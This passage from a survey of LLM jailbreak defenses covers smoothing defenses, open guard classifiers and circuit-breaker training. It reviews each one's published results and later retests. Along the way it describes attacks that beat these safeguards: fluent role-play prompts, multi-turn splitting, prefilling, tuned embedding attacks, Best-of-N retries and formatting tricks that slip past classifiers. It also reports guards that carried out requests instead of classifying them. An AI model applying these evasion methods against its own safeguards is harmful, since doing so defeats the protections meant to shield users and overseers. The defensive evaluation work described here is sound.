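|---|---|---|---|---|---|
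| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Rewriting prompts harmed ordinary answers much less than typing errors or deletions did, and it stopped more attacks than SmoothLLM. DR-Smoothing was somewhat better than semantic smoothing on every measure. Still, more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks succeeded against it, and the only adaptive attack Lin and colleagues tried was PAIR. The policy learns from examples of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

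Lin and colleagues call their defense guaranteed. Their theorem applies to any defense that votes over altered copies, and it promises a success probability of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% guarantee. The exact voting formula requires only about 0.7, so the theorem's bound is valid but far from tight. More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish α for any attack, so the defender has to measure it, and a new attack may have a different value. Pratap and colleagues calculate that showing α is above one half for a single prompt, with 95% confidence, takes at least six copies, even if the vote is unanimous.

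### What the guarantees leave out

Suppose someone writes a story in which a chemist explains a synthesis to an apprentice, and the model supplies the explanation. The prompt has no suffix, and a few typing errors won't change what the story asks for, so in SmoothLLM's formula k is larger than the number of altered characters, and α is zero. Erase-and-check's theorem doesn't apply either, because deleting the last twenty tokens doesn't leave a plainer request.

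A defense can stop an attack that its certificate doesn't cover. In Lin and colleagues' tests, erase-and-check cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 6%. PAIR prompts have no removable suffix, so the drop presumably came from the safety filter, which checks the full prompt as well as the shortened ones. If so, most of the protection would come from an ordinary guard classifier, and the proof would add nothing to it. GCG still succeeded 10.3% of the time on Qwen2.5 with erase-and-check in place. Some suffixes must have been longer than the limit, or the filter must have missed some of the plain requests, which the theorem allows.

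Semantic smoothing, which paraphrases prompts, struggles with fluent attacks such as a chemist's story that contains a request for a synthesis. If the paraphrase preserves the story's meaning, it also keeps the request. Looser paraphrasing might remove the request, but it would also worsen the answers to harmless prompts.

### The August 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions* tested for this problem directly. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts were fluent, and most relied on role-play, invented scenarios or rewording. The team ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without defenses and then with each of five. They tested a sixth defense, which monitors whole conversations, on multi-turn attacks. Before looking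 at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes and what pattern would appear if the assumption were false.

The table shows single-turn success rates in percent. Self-denoised smoothing masks 30% of the tokens and has the model fill in the gaps before the vote.

| Model | Undefended | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-denoised | Semantic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
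| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 | 10.66 | 16.00 | 11.53 |

No defense lowered the mean by more than 2.67 points, and two raised it. The choice of model mattered far more. Granite complied with over half the prompts, while four of the models refused them all without any defense. Pratap and colleagues concluded that the defenses' assumptions do not hold for fluent attacks, and that smoothing can make a model less safe. They suggest that typing errors alter the wording a weakly aligned model has learned to refuse, without changing what the prompt asks for.

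The perplexity filter detected no unusual perplexity in any of its 3,000 records, yet the mean success rate was 1.8 points lower with the filter than without it. Pratap and colleagues tested the statistical significance of some changes for individual models, but not of the changes in the means. Applying their two-proportion test to the means gives a p-value of 0.2 or more for the perplexity filter, about 0.36 for SmoothLLM and about 0.14 for semantic smoothing. These are all above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so differences of this size could easily be noise. A paired test, which compares results prompt by prompt, would be more sensitive.

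The individual figures vary even more. Phi-4's success rate fell by 13 points with the perplexity filter, almost as much as it rose with SmoothLLM. Some of the fall may be real, because the audit also mentions 803 records "filtered" by a separate token-ratio rule and doesn't make clear whether the defense blocked them. But blocking cannot explain why Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%. Erase-and-check should not be able to raise a success rate either, because it only rejects prompts or passes them on unchanged, yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11%. These increases must come from random variation between runs, the judge, or the way the audit implemented the defenses.

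The evidence that SmoothLLM harmed Phi-4 is weak. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise from 24% to 38%, but their table contains 30 comparisons and they did not correct for multiple testing. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with self-denoised smoothing (p < 0.001) is much less likely to be chance. The results support the claim that none of the defenses reliably stopped these prompts, but they don't establish that smoothing makes models less safe.

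The audit's account of erase-and-check is also puzzling. Attack success stayed at 13.16% whether the defense deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the prediction that a fluent attack has no removable part. However, Pratap and colleagues report that the defense missed 91 successful jailbreaks among 283 records in which every shortened version was labeled unsafe. In the method Kumar and colleagues described, one unsafe version is enough to reject a prompt. Either Pratap and colleagues implemented a different method or their labels mean something else.

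Jailbreaks succeeded more often in the multi-turn tests. Pratap and colleagues split harmful requests across four turns, with a monitor reading the growing conversation, and 42.1% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. DeepSeek, which had refused every single-turn prompt, was jailbroken in 75.7% of conversations, and OLMo in 5%. The monitor missed 2,220 of the 2,526 successful attacks but flagged 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues did not run the same attacks without a defense, so their audit cannot show whether the monitor reduced the success rate. They also supplied their own rule for raising an alarm because the monitor's published design did not specify one.

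Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defenses. A determined attacker should do at least as well, which makes the poor results stronger evidence against the defenses. But the prompts were already public, which may be partly why four of the models refused them. Nearly all the information about single-turn defenses comes from the other two models. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labeled the answers, and three people checked only a subset. Chao and colleagues had found that an earlier Llama Guard missed nearly half of real jailbreaks, so the absolute rates are uncertain. The audit did not measure how often the single-turn defenses refused harmless requests.

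### Evidence of production use

There is very little evidence that anyone runs these defenses in a product. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists erase-and-check, but this shows only that the tool exists. The papers on SmoothLLM and DR-Smoothing describe experiments, mostly on small open-weight models, and report no deployment. A frontier developer could add either one without retraining, though it would have to generate several answers to every prompt.

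## Open guard classifiers and guardrail toolkits, 2023 to 2026

Erase-and-check's ordinary safety filter was probably the main reason it stopped fluent attacks. Since 2023, companies and outside groups have released many such filters as standalone guard classifiers that anyone can download. These classifiers take only text as input, so few outside defenses would be easier to adopt.

### How to build a guard classifier

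In *WildGuard* (2024), Rao, Han and colleagues described each step of building a guard model and released it with its training data. Most of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, or the University of Washington.

Building a guard classifier starts with a written list of harms. WildGuard's list has 13 categories under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Other lists cover different harms. BeaverTails, a dataset from Peking University, has 14 categories, including animal abuse, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists politically sensitive topics as a category in Alibaba's guard.

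WildGuard's training set has 86,759 examples, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and the rest are prompts with answers. Language models wrote almost nine tenths of the examples. Some prompts are plainly harmful, and others only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Rao and colleagues also disguised prompts of both kinds as jailbreaks. They extracted jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations, then had each prompt rewritten with two to seven tactics picked at random. Without the disguised harmless prompts, a guard could learn to flag every elaborate role-play.

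To get the answers, the team told a range of models either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 labeled the results. On a sample of 500 items, its labels matched the majority of human annotators 92% of the time for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful answers.

The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on this data to generate the labels as text. WildGuard detects harmful prompts, harmful answers, and refusals. Refusal detection is a separate task because an answer can be harmless and still fail the user, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to stop a Python process.

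Finally, someone has to choose a threshold. A guard of this kind assigns a probability to each label, and an operator can block a text whenever

p(harmful | text) > τ

A lower τ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. NVIDIA offered a similar choice with its guard Aegis, which came in a defensive and a permissive version. Alibaba built the choice into the labels of its guard, Qwen3Guard. Its team trained strict and permissive classifiers on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, and labeled a text "controversial" when the two kinds disagreed. Operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

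Researchers usually grade guards by F₁, a relative of the F₂ score that Alon and Kamfonas used, but with misses and false alarms counted equally:

F₁ = 2C / (2C + M + F)

Here C is the number of harmful texts caught, M the number missed and F the number of false alarms. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts with permissive labels. On NVIDIA's Aegis test set, which has stricter labels, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. So a low score may only mean that the guard and the test use different definitions of harmful.

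### What WildGuard achieved

Rao and colleagues built a test set of 1,725 prompts with answers, each labeled by three people. The table gives F₁ scores in percent. A dash means the guard has no label for that task. BeaverDam is the moderation model trained on BeaverTails.

| Guard | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.7 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 88.6 |
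| GPT-4 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6 | 46.1 | 66.5 | – |
| Aegis (defensive) | 82.0 | 74.5 | 49.1 | – |
| BeaverDam | – | – | 63.4 | – |

WildGuard roughly matched GPT-4, a much larger model, and its biggest lead over Meta's Llama Guard 2 was on jailbreaks. Part of that lead came from the disguised examples in its training data. Training without them lowered its score on disguised prompts from 85.5 to 77.1.

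Each guard tends to do well on its own test set. BeaverDam had the best score of any model on the BeaverTails test set (89.9), but scored only 51.2 on answers to disguised prompts in WildGuard's test. *BeaverTails* (2023) acknowledges that some of its categories overlap and that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

Rao and colleagues also put the guards around a chatbot, Tulu-2, and sent it 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 similarly disguised harmless ones. With no guard, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded. WildGuard cut this to 2.4% and led to the refusal of only one more harmless prompt (0.4%). With Llama Guard 2, 53.1% of attacks still succeeded. With the defensive version of Aegis, 12.4% succeeded, but the guard caused 16% of the harmless prompts to be refused.

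The 2.4% probably overstates WildGuard's effectiveness, because the test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a sister dataset made with the same tactic-mixing method as WildGuard's training data. Safety training on WildJailbreak worked just as well without any guard, lowering the attack success rate to 2.3%.

A guard's F₁ on a test set can also overstate its performance on real traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F₁ is 90%. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the guard correctly flags 900 out of a million prompts and wrongly flags 99,900, so its F₁ falls below 2%.

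### Who borrowed from whom

Outside groups have built their guards largely from developers' data and models. A Peking University team made the BeaverTails dataset from Anthropic's published preference data, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), and had annotators label more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs. WildGuard uses prompts from the same Anthropic data, labels mostly from GPT-4, and a base model from Mistral. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

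PolyGuard builds on data and models from several other organizations. In *PolyGuard*, Priyanshu Kumar, Devansh Jain and colleagues (2025) set out to build a guard for 17 languages, but very little training data existed outside English and Chinese. They machine-translated WildGuard's data and added real conversations, for a total of 1.91 million examples. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned harm categories to the WildGuard part, and a larger Llama model settled disagreements. Llama Guard 3 had taken the categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The team then fine-tuned models from Alibaba and Mistral.

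Developers usually build the guards they release from their own models. Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma, and Qwen3Guard is based on Qwen3. Meta's Llama Guard, which appeared in 2023, covers 14 categories and eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark. Meta and Google released the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can run these guards but cannot check what they were trained on. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy written by the operator as input, along with the text to classify, so the operator can change the list of harms by editing the policy rather than retraining the model.

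Others have used WildGuard's open data to build PolyGuard and, in *FanarGuard* (2025), an Arabic moderation filter. Both address WildGuard's serious weakness in languages other than English. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 40 languages, WildGuard scores 93.9 in English but 17.3 in Arabic and 43.9 on average, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. PolyGuard averages 80.9 and Qwen3Guard 85.0. Mixing languages within a prompt lowered the F₁ of PolyGuard's main version from 94.1 to 88.6 in Kumar, Jain and colleagues' own tests.

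Alibaba's comparison of Qwen3Guard with competing classifiers favors its own product. The reported English average of 90.0 for the largest Qwen3Guard uses the better of two modes, strict or loose, on each of seven test sets, whereas an operator would have to pick one in advance. Using one mode throughout gives 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), between WildGuard's 85.8 and PolyGuard's 87.0. The gap on Chinese prompts is much larger, but it depends partly on Alibaba's own test of political content, where WildGuard scores 17.8 and Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode. WildGuard's builders did not set out to detect that content.

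### What a toolkit adds

A guard returns a label, and another program has to act on it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which also offers the optional perplexity checks, is a toolkit for writing that program.

In an airline's booking assistant, for example, the toolkit's routing rules might send every message to a small detector, pass suspicious ones to a larger guard, and return a fixed reply if the guard flags them. Its dialogue rules keep the conversation on approved paths, so a request for a poem or a political opinion never reaches the main model. When the assistant tries to issue a refund, another rule checks the amount and the customer's identity before the request reaches the payment system.

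Some of these parts can fail while others hold. An attacker who disguises a harmful question from the guard also gets past any routing that relies on the guard's label, but a refund limit written in ordinary code holds even if the attacker has completely persuaded the model. Dialogue rules suit an assistant with a narrow job. They would be much harder to write for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose users may legitimately ask about almost anything.

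### Independent tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Young wrote 145 of these himself, because the guards may have seen the others, which were public, in training. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as corporate or research work. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's fell from 87.1% to 41.5%.

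These figures exaggerate the problem for some guards, because the two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, and most guards correctly pass nearly all of those, but only ten of the new prompts are harmless. The table separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its last two columns are estimates based on Young's totals and assume that each guard passed the ten new harmless prompts at its usual rate.

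| Guard | Harmless prompts passed | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 92% | 85% | 38% |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 44% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron | 90% | 49% | 19% |
| IBM Granite Guardian 3.2 | 66% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97% | 22% | 19% |

The drop is real for the three strongest guards. For Llama Guard 3, the reported 26-point gap almost disappears, since the guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2, which Young singled out for generalizing best, caught half of both the old and the new attacks but allowed only two thirds of the harmless prompts.

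The strong guards may have done worse on the new prompts because they had been trained on the public ones, but Young acknowledges that the new prompts may also be harder. Some of his labels are debatable too. For example, one new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and allowing it is not obviously a mistake.

Young also found that two guards sometimes carried out the request instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. Users of a deployed system wouldn't normally see the guard's output, so the danger depends on how the surrounding program handles it. If the program treats anything other than "unsafe" as permission to continue, the attack gets past the guard.

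Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested guards, alone and in combination, around other models. They counted a harmful goal as achieved if any of up to 80 attempts succeeded, which is a harder standard for a defense than an average over single attempts. The table shows the mean percentage reduction in the success of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The last column shows the change in a quality score for ordinary answers, measured on three other models. Prompt Guard is a small detector from Meta with 86 million parameters.

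| Defense | Text checked | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard + WildGuard | Prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Llama Guard + WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 83.7% | −7.4% |

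Two years after its release, WildGuard was the best single guard in either position. Different guards miss different attacks, so a pair usually stopped more than either guard alone. The strongest combination Luo and Han recommend, five guards plus a step that modifies the prompt, cut attack success by 97.4%. On two newer small models, the reduction was 100% for GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

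Which combination affects harmless users less depends on the measure. On 250 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, the five-guard combination rejected about 8%, while Prompt Guard with WildGuard rejected only 1.2%. But Prompt Guard with WildGuard lowered the quality score on ordinary requests by 6% to 10% on the newer models, while the five-guard combination hardly changed it.

Neither study used multi-turn conversations or attacks adapted to the guards. Nasr and colleagues defeated filter models, among other defenses, with adaptive attacks.

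### Who uses outside guards

Researchers are the best-documented users of guard models, mostly because the models are an inexpensive way to judge whether text is harmful. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, uses Qwen3Guard, and Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 in their audit of smoothing defenses.

Alibaba has used outside work in the same way. Its Qwen team trained a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward. A model can learn to exploit the guard that rewards it, so the team used WildGuard as an independent judge. When the reward covered only safety, WildGuard rated every answer safe, but the refusal rate reached 96.6%. When the reward also covered helpfulness and refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of the answers safe. A much larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% of them safe.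 This is the clearest case of a major developer using an outside group's guard and data, but it was a training experiment, not a filter on a public service.

Companies that run open-weight models have the most reason to use open guard models, since nobody else filters their traffic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes guards such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard as "widely adopted", but does not identify the companies that use them. A listing in a cloud platform's catalogue shows only that customers can run a guard. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, because an automated test that downloads the model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads it once and screens millions of messages adds one.

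None of these papers identifies a frontier developer that runs an outside group's guard in production. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each built their own. They have stronger base models than a university does, and their harm lists have to match their own usage policies. They can use an outside group's prompts and test sets more easily than its finished guard, though a developer that trained a private classifier on WildGuard's data would leave no public trace. Young could not test the commercial filters for comparison because the providers' terms of service restrict adversarial testing.

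## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting, 2024

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) introduced a defense that changes the model itself, unlike guard classifiers, which inspect text from outside it. The change was designed to make the model break down partway through a harmful answer, even if a jailbreak had got it to start one. The ten researchers came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety (a nonprofit) and a startup, Gray Swan AI. Three of them, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, had also worked on GCG, and the team presented the new defense partly as a response to that attack.

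### Where the method came from

The method grew out of representation engineering, which Zou and others introduced in 2023 as a way to read and change a model's activations. A researcher records the activations for many pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and computes the main direction in which the two kinds differ. Adding or subtracting this direction in the activations while the model runs makes refusals more or less likely. In the 2023 work, Zou and others also trained models with a loss calculated from the activations, whereas ordinary training calculates it from the output.

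In early 2024, a method called RMU used a loss of this kind for unlearning, the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model. RMU minimizes

‖h′ − cu‖

on hazardous text, where h′ is an activation in the model under training, u is a random direction and c is a large constant. This pushes the activations somewhere useless. Zou and colleagues found that the constant needed a lot of tuning and that the random direction was unnecessary. They called the wider family of methods circuit breaking, and the version they tested most thoroughly representation rerouting.

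The argument for circuit breakers starts from the weakness that Qi and colleagues had measured, described in terms of activations. Refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state in response to a harmful request. The states that produce harmful answers are still there, and an attack that gets past the refusal can reach them. A harmful answer takes many steps to generate, and the attacker has to keep control through all of them, so a defense that disrupts the harmful states can interrupt the answer at any step.

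### How representation rerouting works

The defender first needs two sets of training text. The circuit breaker set contains the harmful material. To make it, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded examples that closely resembled anything in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test the defense on. The retain set contains text the model should keep processing as before, mostly ordinary conversations, plus harmless prompts that look dangerous.

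Llama-3 already refused many harmful requests, so the team added examples of refusals to the retain set to preserve that behavior. Rerouting also required examples that produced the activations behind harmful answers, but a harmful request tends to trigger a well-trained model's refusal activations instead. The team therefore included harmful answers with the requests removed, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

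Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen and serves as a reference. The other starts out identical, and training changes it. Both copies process the same text. For a given token and layer, let h be the activation in the frozen copy and h′ the activation in the other. On harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Minimizing L_s turns the new activation away from the old one until they are at right angles. Turning it further does not reduce L_s, because L_s is the maximum of the cosine and zero.

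On harmless text, the retain loss is the distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weights change with each step t out of a total of T:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

Zou and colleagues set α to 10 for Llama-3. The weight on rerouting therefore starts near 10 and falls to 5, while the weight on retention starts near 0 and rises to 5. Training begins by disrupting the harmful activations and then increasingly penalizes any damage done elsewhere.

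Each token's activation in these models has 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the frozen model's activation on a harmful token is (3, 4). The copy being trained starts with the same activation, so the cosine and the rerouting loss are both 1. After some training, the copy's activation is (5, 0), and the cosine is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. If the activation then moves to (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and the rerouting loss is also 0.

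Meanwhile, an activation on harmless text may have drifted from (2, 1) to (2.3, 1.4). The retain loss is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If this happens halfway through training, when the harmful activation is at (5, 0), the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 5.75. Most of this loss still comes from the harmful text, so the next step will mainly turn the harmful activation further.

The cosine does not depend on length, so (40, −30) would give the same rerouting loss as (4, −3). In the trained models, the activations on harmful text often became much longer, although the loss did not require this.

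Training doesn't alter the model's original weights directly. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W in place and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zou and colleagues chose LoRA because it made training more stable and did less damage to ordinary behavior. They put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20 and calculated the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. Each model has 32 layers, so the layers after 20 stay unchanged and receive activations they were never trained to handle.

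The procedure took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one GPU. It doesn't add a second model or an extra pass through the existing one.

A user who triggers the defense usually sees the answer turn into meaningless text instead of a refusal. In one test, the team gave Llama-3 the opening of an answer about making an illegal drug. The model's activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards while it was still processing that opening. In a similar test on Mistral, in which the team disguised the drug's name, the activations changed only after the model had begun generating text.

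### Results on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

Zou and colleagues tested the defense with requests and attacks from HarmBench and several attacks they added. HarmBench's classifier labeled the answers, and the team checked the labels by hand. The first seven rows below cover plain requests and attacks that need only a text prompt, although GCG uses the model's weights to find that prompt. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. An embedding attack replaces part of the prompt with optimized numbers that need not correspond to any word. A steering attack adds a direction to the model's activations to suppress refusals.

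The figures are success rates in percent, followed by two capability scores. MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, and the Open LLM score averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning. "RR" marks the models trained with representation rerouting.

| Test | Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Cygnet | Mistral | Mistral + RR | Mistral, trained against GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
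| Written by people | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| TAP, transferred | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 85.8 | 17.5 | 68.7 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Embedding | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
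| Steering | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
| Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 |
| Open LLM | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 |

Rerouting cut the average attack success rate by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3, and it barely changed the capability scores. Prefilling, which exploits the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described, worked about 85% of the time on undefended Llama-3 and 3.3% of the time after rerouting.

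The comparison with the Mistral model trained against GCG also favors rerouting. That model resisted GCG and translated prompts slightly better than the rerouted model, but PAIR still succeeded against it 59.9% of the time. Its lower capability scores are harder to interpret because it had received only supervised fine-tuning, so its defense was not the only difference from the standard Mistral model.

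PAIR was the most successful attack on the rerouted Mistral, and the most successful on the rerouted Llama-3 among attacks that need only a text prompt. Fluent, persuasive prompts were again harder to stop than gibberish, although rerouting stopped far more of them than SmoothLLM had. The tests also had a gap, because none of the optimized attacks in the table was designed specifically to prevent the rerouting. They had their usual goal of making the model begin by agreeing, and the team had chosen the training settings using static attacks.

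To measure over-refusal, Zou and colleagues used 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted output with unusually high perplexity as a refusal, since a rerouted model may produce gibberish instead of declining. Rerouting raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3. They considered the increase modest because Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of the same requests.

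### Images and agents

The same method worked on a model that accepts images, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. The team made extra training data by having one model describe photographs and another write harmful requests and answers about them. They trained only the language part and left the image encoder unchanged. To test the defense, they used 133 harmful pairs of images and prompts, altering the pixels of each image to get the model to begin by agreeing.

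The altered images got harmful answers from the original model 91.0% of the time and from the rerouted model 14.3% of the time. Instructing the model to refuse unsafe requests helped with unaltered images, but altered images still succeeded 96.2% of the time. Rerouting barely changed the model's scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding.

This is a better record than image classifiers have, but the two problems differ. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a cat for a dog needs a single wrong label, and neither label is harmful in itself. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that their method offers no protection against such attacks, because it applies only where there is a kind of output the model should never produce.

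The researchers also tested agents, models that act by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, covering fraud, harassment, disinformation and cybercrime. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them, or 82% when the test forced its answer to begin with a function's name. Rerouting cut these rates to 8% and 14%. The model's score on a test of ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

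### Cygnet

Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that Gray Swan trained with circuit breakers and other methods of controlling activations. Its results are the most impressive in the table. Only the embedding attack had any success against it, and its capability scores were better than the original model's. Zou and colleagues wrote that Cygnet reduced harmful output by about two orders of magnitude, but by their own averages it fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48. They also called Cygnet the first convincing demonstration that a defense could greatly improve the trade-off between capability and safety.

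Cygnet's results can't be credited to rerouting alone. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) says the version Gray Swan offered through its programming interface combined circuit breaking with undisclosed defenses. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors and odd capitals, and keeps trying new versions until one works. With up to 6,000 tries per request, it succeeded against Cygnet on 5% of requests. Its success rate was much higher against the openly released model with circuit breakers, so the undisclosed defenses probably helped.

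The success rate rose when the testers added a system prompt that made Cygnet copy the input's odd formatting in its answers. They had guessed that garbled answers might get past a classifier. The new rate was 67% according to the paper's text, or 86% according to a figure caption. Cygnet also began refusing more requests during the experiments, including harmless ones, which makes the exact rate even less certain.

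In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), human testers also succeeded against Cygnet, obtaining 169 of 240 harmful behaviors (70.4%) before its circuit breaker triggered. This result doesn't contradict Zou and colleagues, who had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but chatbot users can send more than one message.

### Early retests of the released models

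Gray Swan released the code and the rerouted models, and other researchers soon tested them. One of the more favorable results came from *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), which trains a language model to generate GCG-style suffixes quickly. The team used the released code to train circuit breakers into Llama-2-7B, then tried 200 suffixes on each request. No suffix worked on any of the team's 100 test requests, and the suffixes broke the defense on only 10 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. But the team had optimized the generator against the undefended Llama-2, so this was close to a static attack. They suspected the ten successes came from suffixes that produced activations unlike any in the defense's training data.

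In July 2024, two researchers made three simple changes to the embedding attack that Zou and colleagues had used. They did no tuning, yet the attack's success rate rose from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama-3. One change replaced the optimizer, because the original attack was very sensitive to step size. The low success rates in the June paper therefore came from a poorly optimized attack, a mistake already known from failed defenses of image classifiers.

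The embedding attack's relevance to deployed chatbots is less clear. A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. The attack skips the table and feeds the model whatever vectors work best, including ones that correspond to no token. Only someone running the model on their own computer can do this, because a customer of a closed model sends text, which the developer's servers convert to embeddings. The threat therefore applies mainly to open-weight models, and anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to comply or go back to the original release, without the adapter.

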